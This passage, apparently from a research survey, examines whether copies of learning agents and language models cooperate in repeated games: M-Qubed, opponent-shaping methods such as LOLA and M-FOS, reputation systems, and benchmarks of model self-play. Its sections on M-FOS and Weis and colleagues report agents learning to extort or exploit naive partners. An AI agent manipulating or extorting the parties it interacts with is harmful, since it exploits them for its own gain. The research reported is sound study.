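Longer memory also helps with some partners that follow fixed rules. Tit-for-three-tats defects only after three defections in a row, so the best reply is to defect twice and then cooperate. A learner that remembers one round can't tell its first defection from its second, because both leave it in the same state. It can learn the best reply to tit-for-tat and to a version that forgives one defection, but not to tit-for-three-tats.

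Remembering more rounds did not noticeably reduce the copies' final payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, but it takes more time and exposes the learner to greater losses. Each additional round of memory multiplies the number of estimates by four in a two-action game and by 25 in a five-action game, and the loss tolerance grows by the same factor.

### Which parts matter

To find out which features were responsible for the results in the ten games, Crandall and Goodrich tested five modified versions in self-play:

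| Change to M-Qubed | Effect on the average level of compromise |
|---|---|
| Random starting estimates instead of optimistic ones | The largest fall (p < 0.001) |
| No maximin strategy or cautious rule | None detected |
| Continued exploration when play is going well | None detected |
| A learning rate that decreases over time | None detected |
| All of the last three changes together | A small but significant fall (p < 0.001) |

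The random starting estimates were still fairly optimistic, as in the previous section's comparison of Q-learners, so starting every estimate low might have done more damage.

Removing the safety features made no difference in self-play, because copies of M-Qubed rarely need protection from each other, but those features mattered a lot against the seer. Optimism produces much of the compromise, the cautious rule provides the security, and the high loss tolerance keeps the cautious rule from ending the search too early. Crandall and Goodrich warned against reading too much into the smaller differences, since all the copies had similar settings. They also credited the memory of past actions, but none of the five versions removed it, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed.

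### A theorem and a set of experiments

M-Qubed's security theorem covers every matrix game and every opponent, but the evidence that it compromises comes from simulations, mostly of two-player games with no more than five actions. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no learner can cooperate with every adaptive partner. Their result doesn't rule out a theorem that copies of one algorithm will compromise with each other, but Crandall and Goodrich did not prove one for M-Qubed. M-Qubed failed to compromise in the Offset game and in two of the 50 prisoner's dilemma runs, so any such theorem would need conditions on the game, the memory or the probability of success.

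The results also depend on the settings. In Crandall's tests of the 2005 version, copies did best with low learning rates and high discount factors. When their learning rates differed, the slower copy could get a much higher payoff. A user who expects to meet copies with standard settings might therefore gain by choosing a slower rate, so results for identical copies are a less reliable guide to what independent users would get. Crandall extended M-Qubed to games with many physical states, but this required several additional parameters, and he did not analyse in detail how they affect the learner. He also warned that the learner may not suit environments where actions sometimes go wrong, because a partner then finds it harder to recognise an offer.

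For many uses, M-Qubed's greatest limitation is speed. It converged ninth-fastest of 17 algorithms in random games, so it was not unusually slow for its time. But in 2014 Crandall cited it as an algorithm that succeeds only after thousands of interactions, even in simple games. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms over matches of different lengths. By average payoff across all partners, M-Qubed ranked 14th after 100 rounds, 20th after 1,000 and fourth after 50,000. S++ ranked first at all three lengths. It chooses among strategies that it computes in advance from a description of the game, so it has much less to learn from experience.

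More actions make the problem worse. Bouzy and Métivier (2010), in *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, tested the 2005 version against 11 other algorithms in random games. With three actions per player, its rank improved as the matches grew longer, and it finished first in a tournament that repeatedly eliminated the weakest algorithm. With five or more actions, it ranked low even after a million rounds, which Bouzy and Métivier attribute to the number of states it has to learn about. At 30 actions, even one round of memory requires 27,000 estimates, so a million rounds update each estimate only 37 times on average.

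## Does anticipating the partner's learning produce cooperation?

M-Qubed can learn that its moves affect what its partner does next, but it doesn't account for how they affect what its partner learns. Since 2017, researchers have built learning-aware agents that account for this too. Such an agent may accept a loss now to teach its partner to cooperate. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when both players gain.

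### Why ordinary gradient learners defect

Most of these agents use policy gradients. Unlike a Q-learner, a policy-gradient learner directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions in small steps in the direction that raises its expected payoff. A naive learner calculates that direction as if its partner's strategy were fixed.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, studied learners that anticipate their partner's learning in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting therefore raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, while the partner's cooperation raises it by 2.

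Suppose the partner reacts only to the player's last move. Cooperating lowers the player's reward by 1 in the current round, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by more than 1/(2γ), which is 0.52 at the study's discount factor of 0.96. If the partner's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection start at random between 0 and 1, the first exceeds the second by that much in only about one case in nine. Both learners therefore usually begin by defecting more often, which weakens their responses to cooperation and makes cooperating even less worthwhile.

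An agent would do better by cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, but a naive learner has no reason to adopt tit-for-tat itself, because it doesn't count the benefit of influencing what its partner learns. Rewarding a partner's cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by 1 each time, and the benefit comes only after the partner has learned from the reward.

### Looking one step ahead

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, includes it. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two players' strategies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected discounted payoffs. The agent controls $\theta_1$ and calculates its update as follows:

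1. It predicts that its partner will take one naive learning step, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$. The look-ahead rate $\eta$ is the learning rate it assumes its partner has.
2. It estimates its own payoff after that step. For a small step, this is approximately $V_1 + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$.
3. It moves its parameters in the direction that raises this estimate, treating $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ as a constant:

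$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha\left[\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\right]$$

Without the $\eta$ term, this is the naive update. The $\eta$ term multiplies how much a change in the partner's strategy is worth to the agent by how much the agent influences that change.

A simplified example shows why this favours reciprocity. Suppose that the agent cooperates with probability $a$ after its partner cooperates and $b$ after its partner defects, while the partner cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. The long-run average payoffs are

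$$V_1 = 2q - [qa + (1-q)b] - 2, \qquad V_2 = 2[qa + (1-q)b] - q - 2$$

A naive agent lowers both $a$ and $b$, because cooperating only costs it. The partner's learning direction is $2(a-b) - 1$, so the partner learns to cooperate once $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than ½. Since more cooperation from the partner is worth $2-(a-b)$ to the agent, the LOLA directions are

$$a:\; -q + 2\eta(2-a+b), \qquad b:\; -(1-q) - 2\eta(2-a+b)$$

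If all three probabilities start at ½ and $\eta$ is above ⅛, the agent raises $a$ and lowers $b$, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. If $\eta$ is below ⅛, it starts by lowering both, as a naive learner would.

In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, while two naive learners averaged −1.98. The LOLA agents' play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive learners. Each LOLA agent had its own strategy but could read the other's parameters and calculate the other's payoffs exactly. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, their play matched tit-for-tat less often, 66% of the time.

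Foerster and colleagues also tested neural-network agents in the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share was about 60% when the LOLA agents had to infer each other's strategies from their moves.

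In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent also scored higher with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two its partner used. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and another naive learner averaged −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, the averages were −1.04 for LOLA and −1.54 for naive learning. An agent that assumed its partner used LOLA did worse than LOLA against a LOLA agent, averaging −1.17. These tests covered only opponents that learn by gradients, and Foerster and colleagues expected that a broader search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

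### When both copies look ahead

In self-play, LOLA's prediction is wrong because each copy treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with the Tandem game, in which two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ to minimise the losses $(x+y)^2 - 2x$ and $(x+y)^2 - 2y$. Each player is rewarded for raising its own number, but a high total hurts both. Naive learners settle at a total of 1, where each has a loss of zero if their numbers are equal.

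A LOLA agent expects that if it raises its number, its partner will lower its own, so both copies push upwards. Willi and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, setting the LOLA gradients to zero gives a total of about 1.31 and a loss of about 0.41 each.

To fix this, each agent could assume that its partner uses LOLA, then that its partner makes this same assumption, and so on, but this reasoning may never converge. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the predicted steps eventually double in size with each additional level of reasoning.

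COLA avoids the regress by training two neural networks to produce the players' updates, until each update is close to the correct gradient step given the other player's actual update. In the prisoner's dilemma with a look-ahead rate of 1, COLA learned a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat, with a total payoff close to the best possible. At a rate of 0.03, every method in the comparison defected, which fits the simplified example above. COLA needs full knowledge of the partner's payoffs, parameters and gradients.

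Willi and colleagues proved that even updates based on consistent predictions can lead players away from the good outcomes of the Tandem game, so a false belief about the partner cannot fully explain the arrogance.

LOLA's results also depend on which parameters represent the strategy, because a gradient step on the same strategy can change behaviour differently under different parameters. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) rewrote the five cooperation probabilities so that one parameter also affected the agent's behaviour in the other states. The agent could still represent all the same strategies, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. With neural networks, LOLA often learned to defect unconditionally. Their method, POLA, limits how much the agent's behaviour changes in each update instead of how much its parameters change, and it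 learned reciprocity significantly more often than LOLA.

### The partners an agent trains with

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) removed the need to assume a learning rule for the partner. Its method, M-FOS, treats a series of games as one larger game. At each step of the larger game, the agent chooses a strategy, plays an episode with it and observes how its partner changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose strategies that maximize its total reward over the whole series. In matrix games, the agent still observes both players' current strategies.

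M-FOS learned to extort naive learners and to exploit LOLA agents. Extortion strategies, which Press and Dyson described in 2012, make cooperation the partner's most profitable response while the extorter takes most of the gain. To obtain cooperation, Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS agents with naive partners, then gradually replaced those partners with other M-FOS agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the resulting behaviour as similar to tit-for-tat.

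The choice of training partners can determine whether copies of an agent cooperate. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored self-play on a scale from 0 for the worst tournament entrant to 1 for the best. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scored 0.005 after training against naive learners, while the version trained with other M-FOS agents scored 1.03 in a separate test.

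*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, February 2026) obtained cooperation without explicit look-ahead. The agents were sequence models, neural networks that choose each move from the full history of the game. Two agents with separate parameters learned together, playing half of their 100-round games against each other and half against strategies drawn at random. They were not told which kind of partner they faced. Over ten runs, the agents learned to cooperate with each other under both reinforcement-learning methods tested.

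Weis and colleagues then traced how this happened:

1. An agent trained on random strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy and find the best reply within a single game. This is in-context learning, which changes behaviour without changing the network's parameters.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its partner can be led into unfair cooperation.
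3. They let two of these extorters play each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, and their parameter updates then reinforced the change.

Both agents defected if they trained only with each other or were given their partner's identity or strategy at the start, so to cooperate they needed a reason to learn about their partners during play. They needed only their own observations and rewards, but they cooperated only while both kept learning, since the frozen agent in step 2 was exploited.

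Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, announced in November 2026, searches for the learning rule itself. It trains a neural network to adjust an agent's probability of cooperating in each state after each 20-round match. The network uses the agent's payoff table and both players' moves, but not the partner's payoffs, parameters or learning rule. During the main search, 40% of the partners were copies, 40% were naive learners, and the rest nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. Lee and colleagues then added opponents trained to exploit the current rule.

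Copies of DUOS share the finished rule but start with random strategies and learn separately. Both copies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8% by the end. Copies from different training runs followed similar paths. However, the search credited both copies with the average of their payoffs, which directly rewarded joint success and makes it harder to attribute their cooperation to self-interested anticipation.

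DUOS behaved very differently with a naive learner. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's strategy after the first match, the naive learner's cooperation fell to 14.1%. DUOS must therefore have been influencing its partner by changing its strategy over time.

In matching pennies, training DUOS against exploiters reduced what an opponent could gain against it from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS earned less than its partner in six of eight pairings but still had the highest average payoff in the tournament. Its prisoner's-dilemma rule did worse in Chicken, where it did not yield to M-FOS and another method trained to exploit naive learners, so the players mostly crashed. In the Coin Game, the search produced little more than an ordinary policy-gradient rule.

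### Giving weight to the partner's payoff

Look-ahead requires expensive calculations or a long series of training games. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, showed that earlier shaping methods implicitly do something simpler. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Advantage Alignment reinforces an action more if it helps the partner and the interaction has gone well for the agent so far. For two players, the adjusted advantage, as Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) write it in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, is

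$$A^{*}_{i,t} = A_{i,t} + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_{i,k}\right)A_{j,t}$$

Here $A_{i,t}$ is the agent's own advantage in round $t$, $A_{j,t}$ is its partner's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If earlier rounds went better than average for the agent, the sum is positive and the adjustment gives extra reinforcement to actions that help the partner. If they went worse, the adjustment discourages those actions and reinforces ones that harm the partner.

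For example, suppose two copies in Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma currently cooperate half the time. Ignoring later effects, cooperating gives the agent an advantage of −0.5 and its partner one of +1. With $\beta = 2$, almost no discounting and one previous round, the formula gives these values:

| Previous round | Agent's past advantage | Adjusted advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
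| Both cooperated | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Only the agent defected | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Only the partner defected | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Both defected | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The agent learns tit-for-tat, cooperating exactly when its partner cooperated in the previous round. It learns to make amends after exploiting its partner because the formula counts any past gain, including one from the agent's own defection.

The agent needs an estimate of its partner's advantages, which requires information about the partner's rewards. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues report that the method resists exploitation, which is consistent with the negative values in the table. But Lee and colleagues left it out of their tournament after it failed their reproduction tests, so it may be sensitive to how it is implemented.

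Advantage Alignment has nevertheless worked in larger settings. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues applied it to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, where it produced more total wealth than the other methods they tested. They first had to make climate spending 70 times as effective, because selfish behaviour barely hurt the group in the original simulation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used the method to train language models, after ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning had reduced the models' payoffs to the level of greedy play in every game tested.

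An agent that can't see its partner's rewards can try to estimate them from its own. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) do this in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, released in October. For each of its own possible moves, $m$, their agent predicts its partner's reply, $\hat p$. When it values $m$ against a partner's move $p$, it adds, with weight $\alpha$, the value it would itself receive if it played $\hat p$ and its partner played $m$:

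$$\tilde Q(m,p) = Q(m,p) + \alpha\,Q(\hat p,m)$$

The agent must see its partner's moves, and the game must have a similar structure for both players. In Morri and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If $\alpha = 1$ and the prediction is correct, cooperating is worth 6 against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, while defecting is worth 4 and 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. As expected, copies training together reached the best joint payoff in this game. They also reached it in the stag hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma.

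A partner can easily exploit this generosity. Against PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, the agent averaged 0.7 per round and PPO averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore added a second, hostile strategy that subtracts the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's moves fall short of expected cooperation. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile strategy for a fixed number of rounds and then resets the total.

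With this change, the agent and PPO earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6, whether the agent had learned its two strategies beforehand or learned them during play. Two PPO learners earned only 2 between them. Retaliation was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, where players collect apples, do unrewarded cleaning that lets apples grow, and can temporarily disable each other. With PPO as its partner, the switching agent achieved a total score of 16 and the purely cooperative agent 18, though the results varied too much to show a clear difference.

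### Reputation in a group of ten

In larger groups, an agent may meet a partner too rarely to teach it anything. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method called COOPER on ten agents linked in a social network. At each step, the agents met in random pairs, and each could give up 0.3 of its own payoff to add 0.5 to its partner's. Each agent kept a reputation score for every other agent, which it revised using its neighbours' scores and its last two encounters with that agent. All ten trained together with separate parameters, and each learned from its own payoffs how to revise the scores and how to act on them.

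COOPER doesn't predict how partners will learn. Its agents nevertheless cooperated 72.6% of the time in a network with a few well-connected hubs, and they cooperated significantly more than LOLA and Advantage Alignment agents in a ten-agent self-play comparison. Song and colleagues suggest that those two methods made poor use of the reputation scores. The comparison therefore favours an agent designed to use reputation scores, and it provides little evidence about whether anticipating a partner's learning helps in pairs.

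Cooperation fell to 47% when agents could manipulate the scores they shared. It also fell to about 40% with 30 agents and 34% with 60, after the same amount of training. Starting every score at the maximum instead of 0 reduced cooperation among ten agents to 38%, so high initial reputations did not help the way high initial payoff estimates help Q-learners.

The norm that emerged in a fully connected group is also easy to exploit. In Song and colleagues' simplified description, an agent's score falls by 1 when its partner helps it and rises by 1 when its partner refuses. Agents help partners with scores above −0.3 and refuse those below −0.6. Two agents following this norm alternate between helping and refusing each other, so each averages 0.1 per encounter. Song and colleagues call the norm an equilibrium because a single unexpected refusal brings no overall gain. But an agent that always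 refuses still receives help in every second encounter, so it averages 0.25 while its partner averages −0.15.

### Is anticipation necessary?

Copies of a learning agent can cooperate without anticipating each other's learning. Separate Q-learners can learn to play Pavlov, and copies of M-Qubed usually find good compromises. Q-learners can probably succeed where naive gradient learners fail because they switch abruptly between nearly deterministic strategies. A partner with such a strategy can respond strongly to a single move, so cooperating may bring an immediate benefit. Gradient learners usually start with weak responses and change them slowly.

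Foerster and colleagues object that some earlier methods, including M-Qubed, hand-code reciprocity instead of learning it. The objection is fair for algorithms that switch between prepared cooperative and punishing strategies, but less so for M-Qubed, whose optimistic estimates encourage it to search for good outcomes without specifying how to reciprocate.

Anticipation can still produce cooperation where it would otherwise be rare. The best evidence is Foerster and colleagues' original comparison, because their LOLA agents differed from naive learners only in the added term. The more recent methods also changed the training partners, the objective or the information available, so their results don't isolate the effect of anticipation.

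An agent that anticipates its partner's learning can also teach or extort a partner that doesn't anticipate. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS usually exploits naive learners but reciprocates after training with another M-FOS agent. Anticipation may therefore benefit a user whose agent meets only copies of itself, but a naive learner paired with an anticipating agent may end up doing most of the cooperating.

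## How well do copies of one language model cooperate?

Language models learn in a different sense from the agents in earlier sections. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these usually stay fixed while people use the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for learning at inference time, when someone queries the model. In a repeated game, unlike a one-shot game, the model can respond to earlier rounds because the researcher adds each round's moves to the text it reads before its next move.

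Copies of a model also have more in common than two Q-learners with separate tables. Given the same text, they reason in similar ways, and their answers differ only because of random sampling.

### A single round against a copy

The August 2026 benchmark by Sinishaw and colleagues covers Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 smaller open-weight models in one-round games without communication. The researchers told each copy that its counterpart was the same model, gave it the payoff table and instructed it to maximise its own reward. Each copy answered with a probability for each action, and the researchers calculated the pair's expected payoff from the two answers.

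There were seven types of two-player game, with two to ten actions. The researchers rotated the action labels to control for any preference for the first option, and ran each game 12 to 30 times. Including the team games described below, they ran about 53,000 tests. The table uses the two-sided score, where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the highest joint payoff.

| Game type | What the best joint outcome requires | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open-weight models |
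|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The same action | 0.86 to 1.00 | The best come close to the two larger models |
| Stag hunt | Both take the risk | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
| Public goods | Both contribute | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.7 to 0.9 for the same two models |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Chicken | Avoiding a clash | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, mostly near 0 |
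| Battle of the Sexes | One player accepts the other's favourite | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mixed, down to −0.88 |
| Anti-coordination | Different actions | 0.86 to 1.00 | Below −0.5 for several models |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types. Among the open-weight models, size did not predict success, and adding actions did not consistently lower scores. The two larger models ran on their companies' servers under somewhat different conditions, so Sinishaw and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to ability.

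Scores were much lower in games between two teams of two or three copies each, which the researchers ran only with the open-weight models because of the cost. When players had two actions to choose from, every model scored above 0 in the type of game that rewards both teams if enough members of each choose the right action. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored highest, at 0.59. But eight of the 11 models scored below 0 in three of the other five types of game, including the one that rewards teams for behaving alike.

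With three actions, nearly all scores were negative. Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models in team coordination, dropped from 0.13 to −0.12. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the copies had too many possibilities to consider. A team of three can split between two actions in four ways and among three actions in ten ways.

### Why matching is easier than differing

Suppose two copies choose among $K$ options independently, with the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. They match with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is 1 if both always pick the same option. They differ with probability $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is at most $1 - 1/K$. With two options, they can therefore match every time but differ at most half the time.

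Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general result for $N$ agents. The probability that all of them choose different options is at most

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right)$$

Three copies dividing three tasks succeed at most two times in nine.

This explains the negative scores in anti-coordination games. Suppose the players get 1 each for choosing different actions and 0 otherwise. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses either action with equal probability, so they differ in half the rounds, which gives a score of 0. Copies with identical probabilities cannot differ more often than this, so they cannot score above 0. If each copy picks action A 90% of the time, they differ in only 18% of rounds and score −0.64.

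In Battle of the Sexes, the copies have to choose the same action, so one of them must give up its favourite. In Sinishaw and colleagues' example, the player whose favourite they choose gets 3 and the other gets 2, but both get 0 if their choices differ. Two copies that both insist on their own favourite therefore get 0. The best they can do by following the same rule is to each insist half the time, which gives them an average of 1.25 each and a score of 0.04.

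GPT-5.6 Luna could therefore score much higher in these games only if something distinguished the copies' positions or made one outcome stand out to both. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a player number to break the tie. But they also say they queried the copies as Players 1 and 2, so the stronger models may have used those numbers.

Identical agents can break a tie if they can exchange random information. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each player generates a string of random bits, sends it to the others, and takes a role determined by where its string falls in a fixed ordering. Two players using ten bits each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of generating the same string.

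Without communication, copies may fail to coordinate even when they have different labels. Yuan and colleagues gave two copies ten steps to collect eight balls. In one version, a copy could take a ball only if the other copy did not choose it in the same step. In the second version, both had to choose the same ball in the same step. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help them divide the balls. With no randomness in their output, they never completed that task, because after each collision both changed their choices in the same way. More randomness sometimes led them to choose different balls, but it made them worse at choosing the same ball when they needed to.

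Asking each copy to predict the other's move had a similar drawback. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the copies had to match, but only about 30% of the time when they had to differ. Yuan and colleagues solve this by prompting each copy to work out whether a task calls for working jointly, dividing the work or taking turns, and then to take the part its role implies. Average success across their tests was 99.6% with this prompt, up from 71.1% with the prediction prompt. Like the handshake that copies of PCM(S) use, this prompt is a protocol that all the copies share.

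### Superrational reasoning

In the prisoner's dilemma, similarity could give copies a reason to cooperate. If a player is certain that its partner reasons exactly as it does, it may conclude that both will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both. Douglas Hofstadter discussed this idea, called superrationality, in 1983.

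Cooperating can be better even if the two players' choices do not always match. With the 2005 payoffs, suppose a player expects its partner to make the same choice as itself with probability $q$. Cooperating then earns $3q$ on average, and defecting earns $q + 5(1-q) = 5-4q$. Cooperating is better if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

A superrational player treats its own choice as evidence of what the other copy will do, and so cooperates. The usual objection is that its choice does not cause the other copy's, so defecting earns more whatever the other copy does. A player that considers only the consequences of its own move therefore defects.

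Recent models often defect when nothing encourages them to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, games in which each player can gain at the group's expense. They paired the models with copies and with one another, and told each to maximise its own points. In a single round, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Average payoffs were 7% of the way from what universal defection would earn to what full cooperation would earn.

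Sinishaw and colleagues' higher scores in the prisoner's dilemma are consistent with superrational reasoning, but the two studies used different models and prompts. Sinishaw and colleagues told every model that its partner was a copy, so measuring how much that information mattered would require testing the same models without it. Superrationality seems unlikely to explain why Mistral 7B, a small model, contributed readily to public goods. It may instead have picked up a habit of cooperating in training.

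### Cooperation over many rounds

Tewolde and colleagues' models got 59% of the way to full cooperation when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. They got 70% of the way with a mediator that could choose moves for players who delegated to it, and 80% of the way with binding contracts. These averages include pairs of different models.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), the best-known early study, tested GPT-4 and four other language models in games of ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner 0. If its partner defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Different labels, payoff units and cover stories made little difference.

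This was not necessarily a mistake, because the models knew how many rounds there were, which made defecting throughout the only equilibrium outcome. When the researchers told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and then always cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which maximised its own points. It became more forgiving when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

GPT-4's failure to take turns was more clearly a weakness. In Battle of the Sexes, choosing the same option gave one player 10 points and the other 7, so taking turns would have given each an average of 8.5. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing the option that favoured it. They matched in half the rounds, so GPT-4 averaged 5 points and its partner 3.5.

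By round five, GPT-4 could correctly predict its partner's next move, but it did not use that prediction when choosing its own. Coordination improved when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before each of its own. Prediction helped more here than in Yuan and colleagues' task because the partner followed a visible pattern instead of revising its choice in the same way and at the same time as the model.

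Newer models vary widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models on several games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the 2005 payoffs. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over generations of Google's Flash models. These rates combine play against copies, other models and fixed strategies, so they measure a model's general tendency to cooperate, not its success in self-play.

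A partner cannot retaliate after the last round, so play in that round helps to separate possible motives. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves through round nine and never in round ten, as a player concerned only with retaliation would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. It may favour cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have reasoned backward from the final round, and Affonso's data cannot distinguish these explanations.

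### Sharing a limited resource

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran copies of Gemini Pro in separate sessions. In one game, two copies bid for shares of a resource worth 2 in total, and each paid its bid whatever share it received. At the one-shot equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

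The instructions largely determined the outcome. Copies told to consider only the current round settled at the equilibrium. With a longer horizon, they changed their moves slowly, and the outcome depended on how they started. They came close to the best joint outcome when told that everyone would gain from lower bids and instructed to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The best reply to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which earns 1.2, so a copy could have gained in the short term by bidding higher. But the prompt gave them this strategy, a version of tit-for-tat, so they did not have to discover it.

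Yao and colleagues also tested a Cournot game, in which each player chooses a quantity and everyone pays a price that rises with the total. In one run, both copies started at the equilibrium quantity of 5, earning 25 each. One reduced its quantity first, the other followed, and by round five both had reached the joint optimum of 3.75, worth about 28.1 each. Cooperation weakened as the known final round approached. In larger groups, it broke down when the copies could see only the total quantity, even though a player can calculate its own payoff from the total. Yao and colleagues suggest that the copies' cooperation depends on comparing individual players for fairness.

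Crowding problems reward copies for behaving differently from one another. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one or two. An agent gained a point if it used the resource when there was enough room or stayed away when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, though the two sets of runs also differed in other ways.

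Mori and Johnson compare these rates with those of agents that choose at random with a probability matched to the capacity, which overload the resource in 25.9% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 31.25% with four agents and two places. This comparison makes the models look worse than it should, because independent players maximising their own points would, in the symmetric equilibrium, overload the resource in 50% of rounds with three agents and about 57% with four. The smaller models' result is close to these figures, so only the larger models show clear signs of crowding together more than their incentives explain. Mori and Johnson attribute such crowding to agents drawing similar conclusions from the same history.

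### One agent for each user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested some of the newest models on more realistic tasks. They compared teams of agents, each acting for a different user and able to message the others, with a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request. The 77 scenarios involved researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge code before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments, and people arranging a group order or booking.

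| Task and measure | Claude Opus 5: team, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team, coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 30%, 64% | 12%, 32% |
| Merging code: share of the best achievable value | 81%, 92% | 78%, 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5%, 84.3% | 65.3%, 74.2% |

In the group bookings, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that could not exchange messages rarely fulfilled it, and with the computing budget these teams achieved only 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

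These gaps reflect message timing as well as unwillingness to compromise. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had usually been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it acted before the message appeared in the text it was working from. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5 and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73.1% of the cases succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without it.

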